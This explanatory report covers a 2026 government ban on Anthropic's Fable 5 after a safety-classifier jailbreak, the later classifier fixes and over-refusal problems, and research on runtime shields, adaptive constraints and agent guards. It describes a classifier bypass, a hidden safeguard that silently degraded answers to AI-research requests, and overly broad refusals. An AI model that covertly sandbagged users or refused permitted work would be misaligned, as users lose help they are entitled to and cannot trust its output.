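This fix seems rather odd because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was among those that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus's own safeguards prevent it, a user whose request Fable blocks may get much the same help from Opus. The new classifier therefore did more to convince the government that Fable would not do this task than to keep the ability from the public. The fallback makes more sense for tasks that only Fable can do, because switching to Opus then does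 keep the ability from the user.

The new classifier flags more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Anthropic promised to reduce these false positives but didn't say how common they were.

The announcement also omits the number of test prompts behind the 99% figure, how much they varied, and whether the testers adapted their attacks to the new classifier. "Over 99%" covers a wide range of protection. If the classifier blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a nearly 10% chance of getting through at least once. That chance falls to about 0.1% if the classifier blocks 99.99%. The figure applies only to the technique that Amazon found. Anthropic's research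 papers on its weapons classifiers included the number of attempts, refusal rates and the computing power required, so Anthropic could have published similar figures here.

To find other bypasses, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws, and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. It also promised the government earlier access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

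The government began to relax the restrictions on 26 June by approving Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, says they operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

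By then, officials were also intervening before models were released. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers. An executive order signed in June had created a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Participation was voluntary, and the framework was still unfinished when Fable returned.

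### A proposed score for jailbreaks

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
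| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Amazon's finding would presumably score low on capability gain, given Anthropic's tests on weaker models. It would also score low on breadth if Anthropic was right that the bypass worked in only one specific instance. The other two scores are harder to guess.

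The capability criterion reflects Anthropic's side of the June argument, because it scores a jailbreak against what people can already do without it. An official who thinks any hole in a Mythos-class model's safeguards is unacceptable would probably reject that baseline. The comparison is still reasonable, because a government that ignored what other models can do might withdraw one product while leaving the same ability on sale elsewhere.

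The proposal did not include a scale, weights for the four criteria, or a total score at which a developer should withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start introducing preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said it expected to share more details soon. By early December 2026, it had apparently not published a finished version, and its later announcements about Fable's safeguards describe false positives and robustness without using the score.

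### From hidden to visible fallbacks

Just before the order, Anthropic had changed a different safeguard, which covered requests about developing advanced language models, because users complained. Anthropic had disclosed in Fable's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, that the model would recognise such requests and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

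Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic as saying that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand attackers who can probe it and see whether each attempt triggers it. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and introduce it quickly with very few false positives.

That is an advantage for a developer in a hurry to meet a new requirement. But a user who gets a poor answer because of a hidden safeguard can't tell whether the model could have done better, so they won't know when to report a false positive. Outside testers might underestimate what the model can do for a similar reason. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

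### Loosening the biology filter

Fable's biology classifier was far stricter than its cybersecurity one. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that Fable could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Users who asked about their own lab results could therefore end up with a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company narrowed the classifier.

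Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier, as it had done for its weapons filters. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now answer many more everyday health questions and help healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5, which left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

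Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses. Anthropic gives no miss rate from before or after the change, and the fall in fallbacks isn't enough to work one out. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old classifier sent 1,000 requests a day to the weaker model, ten of them harmful, and that the new one sends 150. Fallbacks fall by 85% whether those 150 include all ten harmful requests or only five, but in the second case five harmful requests a day now get through to Fable.

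The cybersecurity filter later blocked fewer requests. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September with new security and privacy safeguards, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, cybersecurity must have accounted for roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

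Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, which would mean it reduced false positives without letting more harm through. That is plausible, since a better classifier can do this, but Pogorelec reports no miss rates to support the claim. It's also impossible to tell whether programmers have recovered what they lost in June, because Anthropic never said how many extra requests the emergency classifier blocked.

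Professionals who need the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic can therefore keep a strict filter for the public without denying these abilities to a hospital laboratory or a security firm. However, these users have to prove who they are and wait for approval.

### Delaying a release instead

In August, Anthropic defended launching Fable with a very broad biology filter, saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. But *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of November, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches.

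Amodei disclosed the pause in an essay on 30 November. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the models' alignment (how well they follow human intentions and values). He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the postponement. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Of these measures, only the release pause concerns the kind of filter that had caused trouble in June.

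Holding a model back is less disruptive than repairing it in service. The delay disappoints customers but doesn't break anything they use, because nobody has built a product on the model yet. Developers can also adjust the classifiers without being under a government order, but they lose the evidence from real use. Fable's testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's bypass came to light only after the release. Developers would probably find some of these problems by waiting longer, but not all of them.

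A developer that delays also loses sales and part of its lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially so soon after the company's stock market debut on 19 November, but it counts against the idea that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

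Critics were also pressing Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of the debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared a few days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics were mainly worried about AI systems building their own successors, which better misuse classifiers would do little to prevent.

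The pause covers general releases, so Anthropic could presumably still give new models to vetted customers, as it did with Mythos. The pause is also voluntary, and Constantin's report mentions no date or error rate that would end it. Anthropic can therefore decide for itself when the classifiers are good enough.

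## Can a runtime shield hold a robot or vehicle to a stricter limit?

A runtime shield relies on predicting the effects of an action. The effects of braking a car or moving a robot's arm are much easier to predict than whether an answer from Claude will help someone build a weapon, which the filters around Claude can only estimate.

The shield uses the current state, such as position and speed, to compute which actions would leave the system able to stay safe. If the policy chooses one of these actions, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a safe action, ideally the one nearest to the policy's choice. The shield doesn't need access to the policy's weights, so engineers can add it to a policy that somebody else trained. To enforce a stricter limit, they recompute the safe actions without changing the policy.

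A shield sometimes has to block an action that does no immediate harm. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The shield must intervene while the car can still stop, long before the edge.

### Shields computed from a specification

Alshiekh and colleagues start from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

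Software combines the specification with a simplified model of the tank and treats the result as a game in which the shield chooses the valve settings and the environment chooses the worst flows the model allows. The software starts with all the states that satisfy the specification. It removes any state where every action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the shield can keep the tank safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the tank in this region.

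For the tank, this means the shield won't open the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve could let in 6 litres over three seconds while nothing flows out, enough to take the tank from 94 litres to the limit. If a regulator lowered the limit to 90 litres, engineers would recompute the shield, and by the same arithmetic it would not open the valve above 83 litres.

One version of the shield checks each action the policy chooses and replaces the unsafe ones, so it works even after the policy has finished learning. The replacement can be any safe action, or the highest-ranked safe one if the policy ranks its options.

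The guarantee holds only if the tank starts in the winning region and never behaves in a way the model rules out. If 3 litres a second flowed in, for example, the tank could overflow despite the shield. The model can be crude, but it has to include the worst the environment might do. A more pessimistic model makes the guarantee more dependable, but the shield then blocks more harmless actions.

### Control barrier functions

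The other main construction suits systems whose position and speed vary continuously. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual condition that an action u must satisfy in state x:

∇h(x)ᵀ (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. Here f describes how the state changes by itself, B describes the effect of the action, and ∇h describes how h responds to small changes in the state. The constant α is positive. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, meaning the system is far from the limit. As h approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the shield picks the one with the smallest squared distance from the policy's choice. If the system starts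 in the safe set, these actions keep it there.

A control barrier function makes this possible. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied the idea to adaptive cruise control in a 2014 paper, which *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) cites. *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem* (2023) suggests that the method's greatest use may be to make an existing controller safe, which is what a retrofit requires.

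This guarantee also depends on the model. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances, the guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the original safe set. The guarantee also requires the system to always have an action that satisfies the condition. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s hasn't crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) notes that engineers therefore usually have to choose a smaller set of states in which they can keep the system.

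A shielded system can be safe and still fail to complete its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines systems that would always reach their target under their original controller. With the shield added, some can stop in the wrong place, circle endlessly or drift away.

### A stricter stopping distance

Suppose a vehicle is 5 m from an obstacle, can brake at 3 m/s² and has to stop at least m metres short. At speed v it needs v² ÷ (2 × 3) metres to stop, so its speed may not exceed

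v = √(2 × 3 × (5 − m))

Raising m from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the speed limit from about 5.2 m/s to about 4.6 m/s. The engineer doesn't have to change the policy that drives the vehicle.

A control barrier function for this vehicle is the spare distance it would have after stopping, h = 5 − m − v²/6. If α is 1 per second, the vehicle meets the condition by braking at a rate of at least 3 × (1 − h/v).

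| Speed at 5 m from the obstacle | Braking required when m = 0.5 | Braking required when m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 1.6 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 2.8 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |

At 4 m/s, the stricter limit just makes the vehicle brake harder. At 5 m/s, it demands more braking than the vehicle has.

The assumed braking rate matters as much as the margin. If a wet road reduced braking to 2 m/s², a vehicle travelling at the stricter limit of 4.6 m/s would need 5.25 m to stop and would hit the obstacle. An engineer who allowed for wet roads would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 m/s, which would slow the vehicle unnecessarily on dry roads.

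### When no safe action is left

At 5 m/s, the vehicle can stop in about 4.2 m, leaving 0.8 m to the obstacle, which was enough under the old limit. If the new limit takes effect at that moment, no action satisfies it, because even full braking leaves the vehicle about 0.7 m too close. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that the calculation behind these shields may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with what the brakes or motors can do. They derive tests that find such conflicts in advance for certain simple systems.

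In the example, the vehicle could have met the new limit by braking fully if it had been warned 0.13 seconds earlier. A carmaker that tightens a limit through a recall can avoid this problem by installing the change while the car is parked, but a robot that discovers a new obstacle while moving has to adapt immediately.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes shields designed for such robots. Before the robot starts, engineers list every individual requirement it might face, such as avoiding a particular patch of floor, and software computes one shield for each. Ten possible requirements need ten shields, whereas preparing one for every combination would take 1,024. When the robot learns which requirements apply, the software combines their shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. It also has to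 remove actions that lead to dead ends, where one shield would allow only a left turn and another only a right turn.

In simulated navigation, preparing the shields took a few minutes, and adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Recomputing the shield from scratch took up to five times as long. The robots never broke a safety requirement, as the researchers expected from the method's proof. But a few seconds is a long time for a vehicle, which travels 15 m in three seconds at 5 m/s.

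Corsi and colleagues call the problem of moving from one shield to the next "safe handover". They treat everything the robot hasn't yet observed as unsafe, so that it always stays inside the area it has observed. The robot keeps using the old shield until it reaches a state that the new one can handle. This works for obstacles that were there all along, because the robot was already treating unobserved areas as unsafe. It wouldn't work for a stricter stopping distance that nobody had anticipated, since the old shield may already have let the vehicle go too fast to meet it.

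### A shield that takes new limits as pictures

Some limits are difficult to write as equations, such as not sweeping objects into a certain part of a table. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify such a limit with a picture of the forbidden outcome. The shield uses a world model, a neural network that converts camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. Another network scores how similar the current situation is to the forbidden picture.

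The researchers trained the shield on futures simulated by the world model. It learned to predict how close the robot will come to the forbidden situation even if the robot does its best to avoid it from then on. Any image in the dataset could serve as the forbidden one during training, so a user can later supply a different picture without retraining the shield. If the shield predicts that the robot would come too close, a separate avoidance policy takes over.

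Agrawal and colleagues tested these avoidance policies in a simulation of a car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. They started the car at 250 positions from which it could avoid the forbidden region.

| Shield | Limit | Share of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from images | Fixed in training | 90.8% |
| AnySafe, learned from images | Set by the user | 92.4% |
| Given exact positions | Fixed in training | 96.0% |
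| Given exact positions | Set by the user | 98.8% |

AnySafe beat the fixed image-based shield by four runs, which is too few to show that it is safer. Agrawal and colleagues also tested the fixed shields against only one region, in the centre. Still, these results give no sign that making the shield adaptable made it less safe. Working from images seems to have hurt performance more, since both shields with exact positions did better.

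Enforcing a stricter distance also required no retraining. The researchers set the same shield to keep the car at least 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m from the forbidden point, and its average closest approach rose from 0.38 to 0.48 to 0.57 m. However, between 8% and 12% of the runs still entered the forbidden region. A shield computed from a correct model would have prevented this, because every run started from a position where the car could stay out of the region.

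In another AnySafe experiment, a person controlled a real robot arm to sweep small objects across a table. AnySafe was compared with three fixed shields, each trained for a different part of the table. When a new forbidden region was set between two of these parts, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed shields did. However, AnySafe has only learned to handle images from the world model's training data, so a new requirement about a kind of accident missing from that data would probably need new data and more training.

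### Choosing among old policies instead of retraining

*TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2026) adapts to a new limit by choosing from a library of policies already trained for different goals. At each step, software scores every policy by how well it should do on the new task, minus a weighted penalty for its risk under the new limit, and carries out the action with the best score. This requires no new training, though it isn't a shield in the strict sense.

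In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a circular barrier. Chehade and colleagues compared a library of 39 policies with a new policy trained for this goal and barrier under a cost limit. Training the new policy took 750,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained for the task | 99.7% | 24.0% |
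| TRAM, low risk weight | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, medium risk weight | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, high risk weight | 10.2% | 8.6% |

At the low and medium weights, TRAM did worse than retraining on both measures. At the high weight, it entered the barrier much less often but failed at its task nine times out of ten, and a robot that rarely gets anywhere has fewer chances to enter the barrier. The penalty probably contributes to the task failures, because it depends only on the policy and stays the same however far the robot is from the barrier.

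Retraining didn't meet the requirement either, because the new policy's target was to enter the barrier in at most 10% of runs. TRAM's 8.6% is below that target, but a separate test with the same settings gave 11.7%. Enlarging the barrier's radius from 0.18 to 0.30 in that test raised the figure to 19%, and the robot reached the goal in fewer than 9% of runs.

TRAM also saves less time than it appears to. It skips the 40 minutes of training, but someone has to estimate each policy's risk whenever the barrier changes. In a separate timing study, 200 trial runs of one policy took about three minutes. Doing the same for all 39 policies would take about two hours on one machine, or a few minutes on many machines in parallel. TRAM makes most sense when retraining is forbidden or takes a lot of time or computing, which is hardly the case for a policy that trains in 40 minutes.

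### Adaptive shields in simulated traffic

In traffic, the danger of an action depends on what other drivers do, so a fixed safety margin may be too small on a busy road and too large on an empty one. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a shield that adjusts its threshold as the car drives. The shield begins each trip with a risk budget and measures risk mainly by how close the car gets to others. At every step, it divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, then lowers the result in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the risk of the policy's action would exceed this limit, the shield substitutes a less risky action.

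With a budget of 10 units for 100 steps, the car may spend 0.1 units per step. If it has spent 6 units by halfway, the allowance falls to 0.08 units per step. An operator can tighten the limit by reducing the budget, but doing so during a trip can again leave no safe action. If the budget were cut to 5 units at the halfway point, the car would already have overspent, and no action could pass the check.

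Tomashevskiy tested the same trained policy with and without the shield in four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. With the shield, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, without any change to the policy's weights. The improvement varied a lot, however. When cars had to merge into the most changeable traffic, the shield only reduced the rate from 2.5% to 2.0%.

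In the detailed results for the merging task, collision rate, closeness to other cars and minimum distance have identical standard deviations at every level of change, although they are measured on different scales. Some of these numbers are probably copying errors, so the exact figures are hard to trust.

Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiments used short training and few repetitions, and that simulated collisions cannot replace tests on real vehicles. The guarantee assumes that a safe enough alternative always exists. This is a strong assumption in real traffic, because a car that brakes hard to avoid one vehicle may be hit by the one behind.

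*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a second shield, which is meant to act before the danger appears. It forecasts how much the traffic is about to change and tightens its threshold if that change is larger than those the policy has recovered from in the past. In simulated merging, the share of steps with a safety violation in the 1,000 steps after a traffic change fell from 6.9% to 5.1%. Adding a penalty during training lowered it to 4.4%.

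The traffic changed every two steps on average, so those 1,000 steps included about 500 further changes. The result therefore shows fewer violations in constantly changing traffic but provides little evidence of how quickly a car recovers from a single change. The policy was also still learning during the test, whereas a retrofit would apply to a system that has finished training. Without a full analysis of driving performance, it's unclear whether the shielded cars drove more skilfully or just more cautiously.

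### Guards for software agents

A software agent also takes actions, such as sending emails, running code or changing files, and an operator can check each one before it happens. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such a system around the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without changing its weights. The system keeps a collection of written safety rules, permissions and lessons from earlier tasks, which it updates after every task. It also has a guard, a smaller language model that judges whether an action is safe. The researchers retrained the guard after the first 512 tasks.

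The test of SafeCoEvo used a sequence of 1,024 tasks, many of which included attempts to trick the agent. With no added protection, 74.7% of tasks ended in an unsafe outcome. A fixed guard reduced this to 28.1%, and the best competing system that learned from experience reached 24.1%. SafeCoEvo reached 14.0% and completed 76.1% of the tasks, compared with 63.9% for that competitor, so it didn't become safer just by refusing to act.

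On 300 new tasks, with no further updates, 7.7% of SafeCoEvo's outcomes were unsafe. The rate was the same with the original guard, so most of the improvement must come from the written rules and lessons. This is encouraging for a developer facing a stricter requirement, because rules are much easier to change than weights. However, Cheng and colleagues kept the definition of harm constant, so they didn't test how well the system adapts to a new one.

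A shield for a water tank can provide a much stronger guarantee than one unsafe outcome in thirteen tasks, because engineers can list the tank's possible states and work out what each valve setting might do. Nobody has a comparable model of everything that could follow from an email or a piece of code, so the guard has to estimate risk from examples, and it makes mistakes. On one public test, the retrained guard caught only 75.5% of unsafe cases, up from 72.8%, and became slightly worse at recognising safe ones.

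The system also learns about a danger only after a task ends, when the benchmark reports whether the outcome was unsafe. In ordinary use, someone would have to notice and report the harm, and the report would come too late to protect the person affected.

Firm guarantees are possible for some parts of an agent's behaviour. Ordinary software can block every call to a tool that deletes files, whatever the language model writes. But an agent that can still run code or overwrite files can destroy them in other ways.

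## Can a system be trained so that its limit can be changed later?

A developer who expects requirements to tighten can train a policy to work under many different limits, so that an operator can later set a lower one without retraining. This approach differs from a runtime shield, which corrects a policy's actions without changing the policy. Researchers have mostly tried the approach on simulated robots and vehicles, where harm is easy to count, and more recently on language models.

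### The price of a limit

In constrained training, the policy earns a reward for doing its task and incurs a cost for events its designers want to avoid, such as one point for each collision. The goal is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the average reward that the policy π earns per run, C(π) is its average cost and d is the limit. The usual method combines the two scores in an expression called the Lagrangian:

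L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a price, in units of reward, on each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard adjustment:

λ ← max(0, λ + β (C − d))

Here C is the latest estimate of the policy's cost and β sets the size of each step. The value of λ rises while the policy's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Once training has settled on the best policy, λ also equals the reward lost for each unit the limit is tightened.

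Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The fast one earns 100 at a cost of 20, and the cautious one earns 60 at a cost of 4. The operator can mix them by choosing one at random for each trip.

| Limit on average cost | Share of trips using the fast policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100 |
| 20 | 100% | 100 |
| 10 | 37.5% | 75 |
| 4 | 0% | 60 |
| 3 | No mix qualifies | None |

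For a limit between 4 and 20, the multiplier is (100 − 60) ÷ (20 − 4) = 2.5. At that value the two policies score the same, because 100 − 2.5 × 20 and 60 − 2.5 × 4 both equal 50. The fast policy scores higher when the multiplier is below 2.5, and the cautious policy scores higher when it is above 2.5.

Tightening the limit from 30 to 20 doesn't reduce reward, and going from 20 to 18 reduces it by only 5 units. Going from 4 to 3 is impossible because even the cautious policy would exceed the limit by 1, so the multiplier would keep rising during training without producing a policy that qualifies. This can't be predicted from the multiplier at looser limits, since it is 2.5 at a limit of 5 just as it is at 19. With more policies to choose from, the multiplier would usually rise as the limit fell, because training first uses the ways of avoiding harm that lose the least reward per unit of harm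 avoided.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, prove that their training method keeps to a limit only if some policy has an average cost within that limit. They also tested the method on a grid where the robot sometimes moved in the wrong direction. When the robot's movements became too unreliable, an exact solver could find no policy within the limit.

A limit can also be achievable but leave the system useless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same cost limit of 20 to six simulated tasks. In two of them, pushing an object and pressing buttons, the standard Lagrangian method stayed just under the limit, but all four training methods earned almost no reward.

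These limits apply to averages, which may not be what a regulator intends. With a limit of 10, the delivery robot still uses the fast policy on three trips in eight, at twice the limit. Tomashevskiy points out that a policy can meet an average limit and still take individual unsafe actions. If the limit of 10 applied to the policy used on each trip, only the cautious one would qualify, and the reward would be 60 instead of 75. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any limit above zero permits some violations, so the right limit for accidents involving autonomous cars is zero. Neither of the delivery robot's policies could meet a limit of zero.

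### Making the limit an input

Ordinary constrained training fixes the limit at the start. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that changing the limit during training can make the multiplier unstable, so each new limit needs a new training run. A constraint-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the limit as an input, alongside what the robot observes. If the operator enters a lower limit, the same weights produce more cautious behaviour.

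Simply adding the limit to the robot's observations works badly, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their own method first learns to estimate the future reward and cost of an action under any limit. It splits each estimate into two parts:

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

The first part, ψ, depends on the situation s and the action a, while the second, z, depends only on the limit d. If z changes smoothly with the limit, the method can estimate values for untried limits. It then calculates the best actions for many different limits and trains a single policy to imitate them.

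Yao and colleagues trained a policy at limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested it at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. The table shows how far the average cost exceeded the ten limits it had not been trained on, counting any cost below the limit as zero excess. The last column shows results for a simpler approach that blends the outputs of two policies, each trained for a fixed limit.

| Simulated task | Yao and colleagues' method | Limit added to observations | Blend of two policies |
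|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving in a circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car moving in a circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone moving in a circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone moving forwards | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Four-legged robot running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

An excess of 3.25 is minor when the limit is 70 but serious when it is 10, and the averages don't show at which limits the excess occurred. Only two of the new limits, 10 and 15, were stricter than any used in training. Most of the test therefore measured how well the policy handles limits between those it was trained on, which is easier than meeting stricter ones.

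Blending worked well for the four-legged robot and very badly for the drone moving forwards. The delivery robot can mix its policies safely because it follows one of them for a whole trip. Blending at every step is riskier because if one policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average could steer into it.

### Newer policies and strict limits

Most of the later methods learn from recorded behaviour instead of trial and error. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) describes CAPS, a system that trains several policies together, ranging from the most rewarding to the least costly. At each step, CAPS adds the cost so far to the lowest future cost predicted after each policy's proposed action. It discards the actions that would break the limit and takes the most rewarding of the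 rest. If every action would break the limit, it takes the least costly one. One version kept within the limit on 34 of 38 simulated tasks. Chemingui and colleagues suggest using such a system in farming, where rules on water and nitrogen change over time.

Brahmanage and Kumar's policy takes the remaining budget as an input and is trained on the whole range of possible budgets. They compared five adjustable methods on the same 38 tasks, which fall into three groups. Only theirs and CAPS kept average costs within the limit in all three groups. In the driving group, theirs earned a normalised reward of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for CAPS.

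Those results average over three limits, which can hide failures at the strictest one. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for strict limits (10%, 20% and 30% of each task's maximum cost) separately from those for loose limits (70%, 80% and 90%). The table covers eight tasks and four adjustable methods, including the paper's own method, also called GAS. A cost above 1 is over the limit.

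| Method | Reward, strict | Cost, strict | Tasks over the limit, strict | Reward, loose | Cost, loose | Tasks over the limit, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.67 | 1.12 | 5 of 8 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0 of 8 |
| CAPS | 0.58 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1 of 8 |
| CCAC | 0.55 | 1.31 | 3 of 8 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1 of 8 |
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0 of 8 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0 of 8 |

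The Constrained Decision Transformer never exceeded a loose limit on average, but it exceeded the strict limits on most tasks. A developer who tested it only at loose limits would overestimate how reliably it stays within stricter ones.

Bai and colleagues offer an explanation. Policies of this type receive a target reward and a target cost, and imitate recorded runs that achieved both. The researchers' bound on how far a policy may miss its target is proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the share of recorded runs that match the target. If α falls from 10% to 1%, 1/α + 2 rises from 12 to 102, which makes the bound 8.5 times looser. The actual error could be much smaller than the bound. Still, α may be small under a strict limit, which often requires behaviour that is both careful and successful, because there may be few recordings of such behaviour.

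To compensate, Bai and colleagues gave such recordings more weight in training and added a penalty for cost. Their policy still exceeded the limit on 5 of 34 tasks, compared with 11 for the Constrained Decision Transformer, and its worst cost was about two and a half times the limit. A developer who expects a stricter limit should probably collect examples of careful behaviour in advance.

A policy may also meet a new limit by doing very little. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called SCARED to handle unfamiliar tasks and different cost budgets. In one test, it had to find a goal on a grid of 81 squares with 25 hidden obstacles, learning where they were by hitting them. The obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in the test. The agent kept almost all its runs within budget. Training had already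 included many different budgets, so the test is better evidence of how the agent handles new tasks than of how it handles new limits.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that SCARED became too cautious as the budget varied. With a budget near 1, it earned a reward below 10, while the newer method earned more than 40 and also stayed within budget. A third method earned even more but had an average cost of about 6.

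With any of these policies, an operator can change the number in a requirement, but not what counts as harm. The method in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) makes it easier to change what counts as harm, because it separately stores what the system has learned about costs, rewards and the environment. When the definition of cost changes, the developer still has to retrain the system, but updates only one table of weights instead of the whole network.

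### Adjustable limits in language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues applied constrained training to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers. Here they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a separate model to predict each judgment. They then trained the language model to maximize predicted helpfulness while keeping predicted harm under a limit. A multiplier, adjusted automatically during training, set how heavily harm counted against helpfulness. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, had fallen from about 53% to 2.5% on their evaluation set, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The limit was fixed during training, so a stricter one would require another round.

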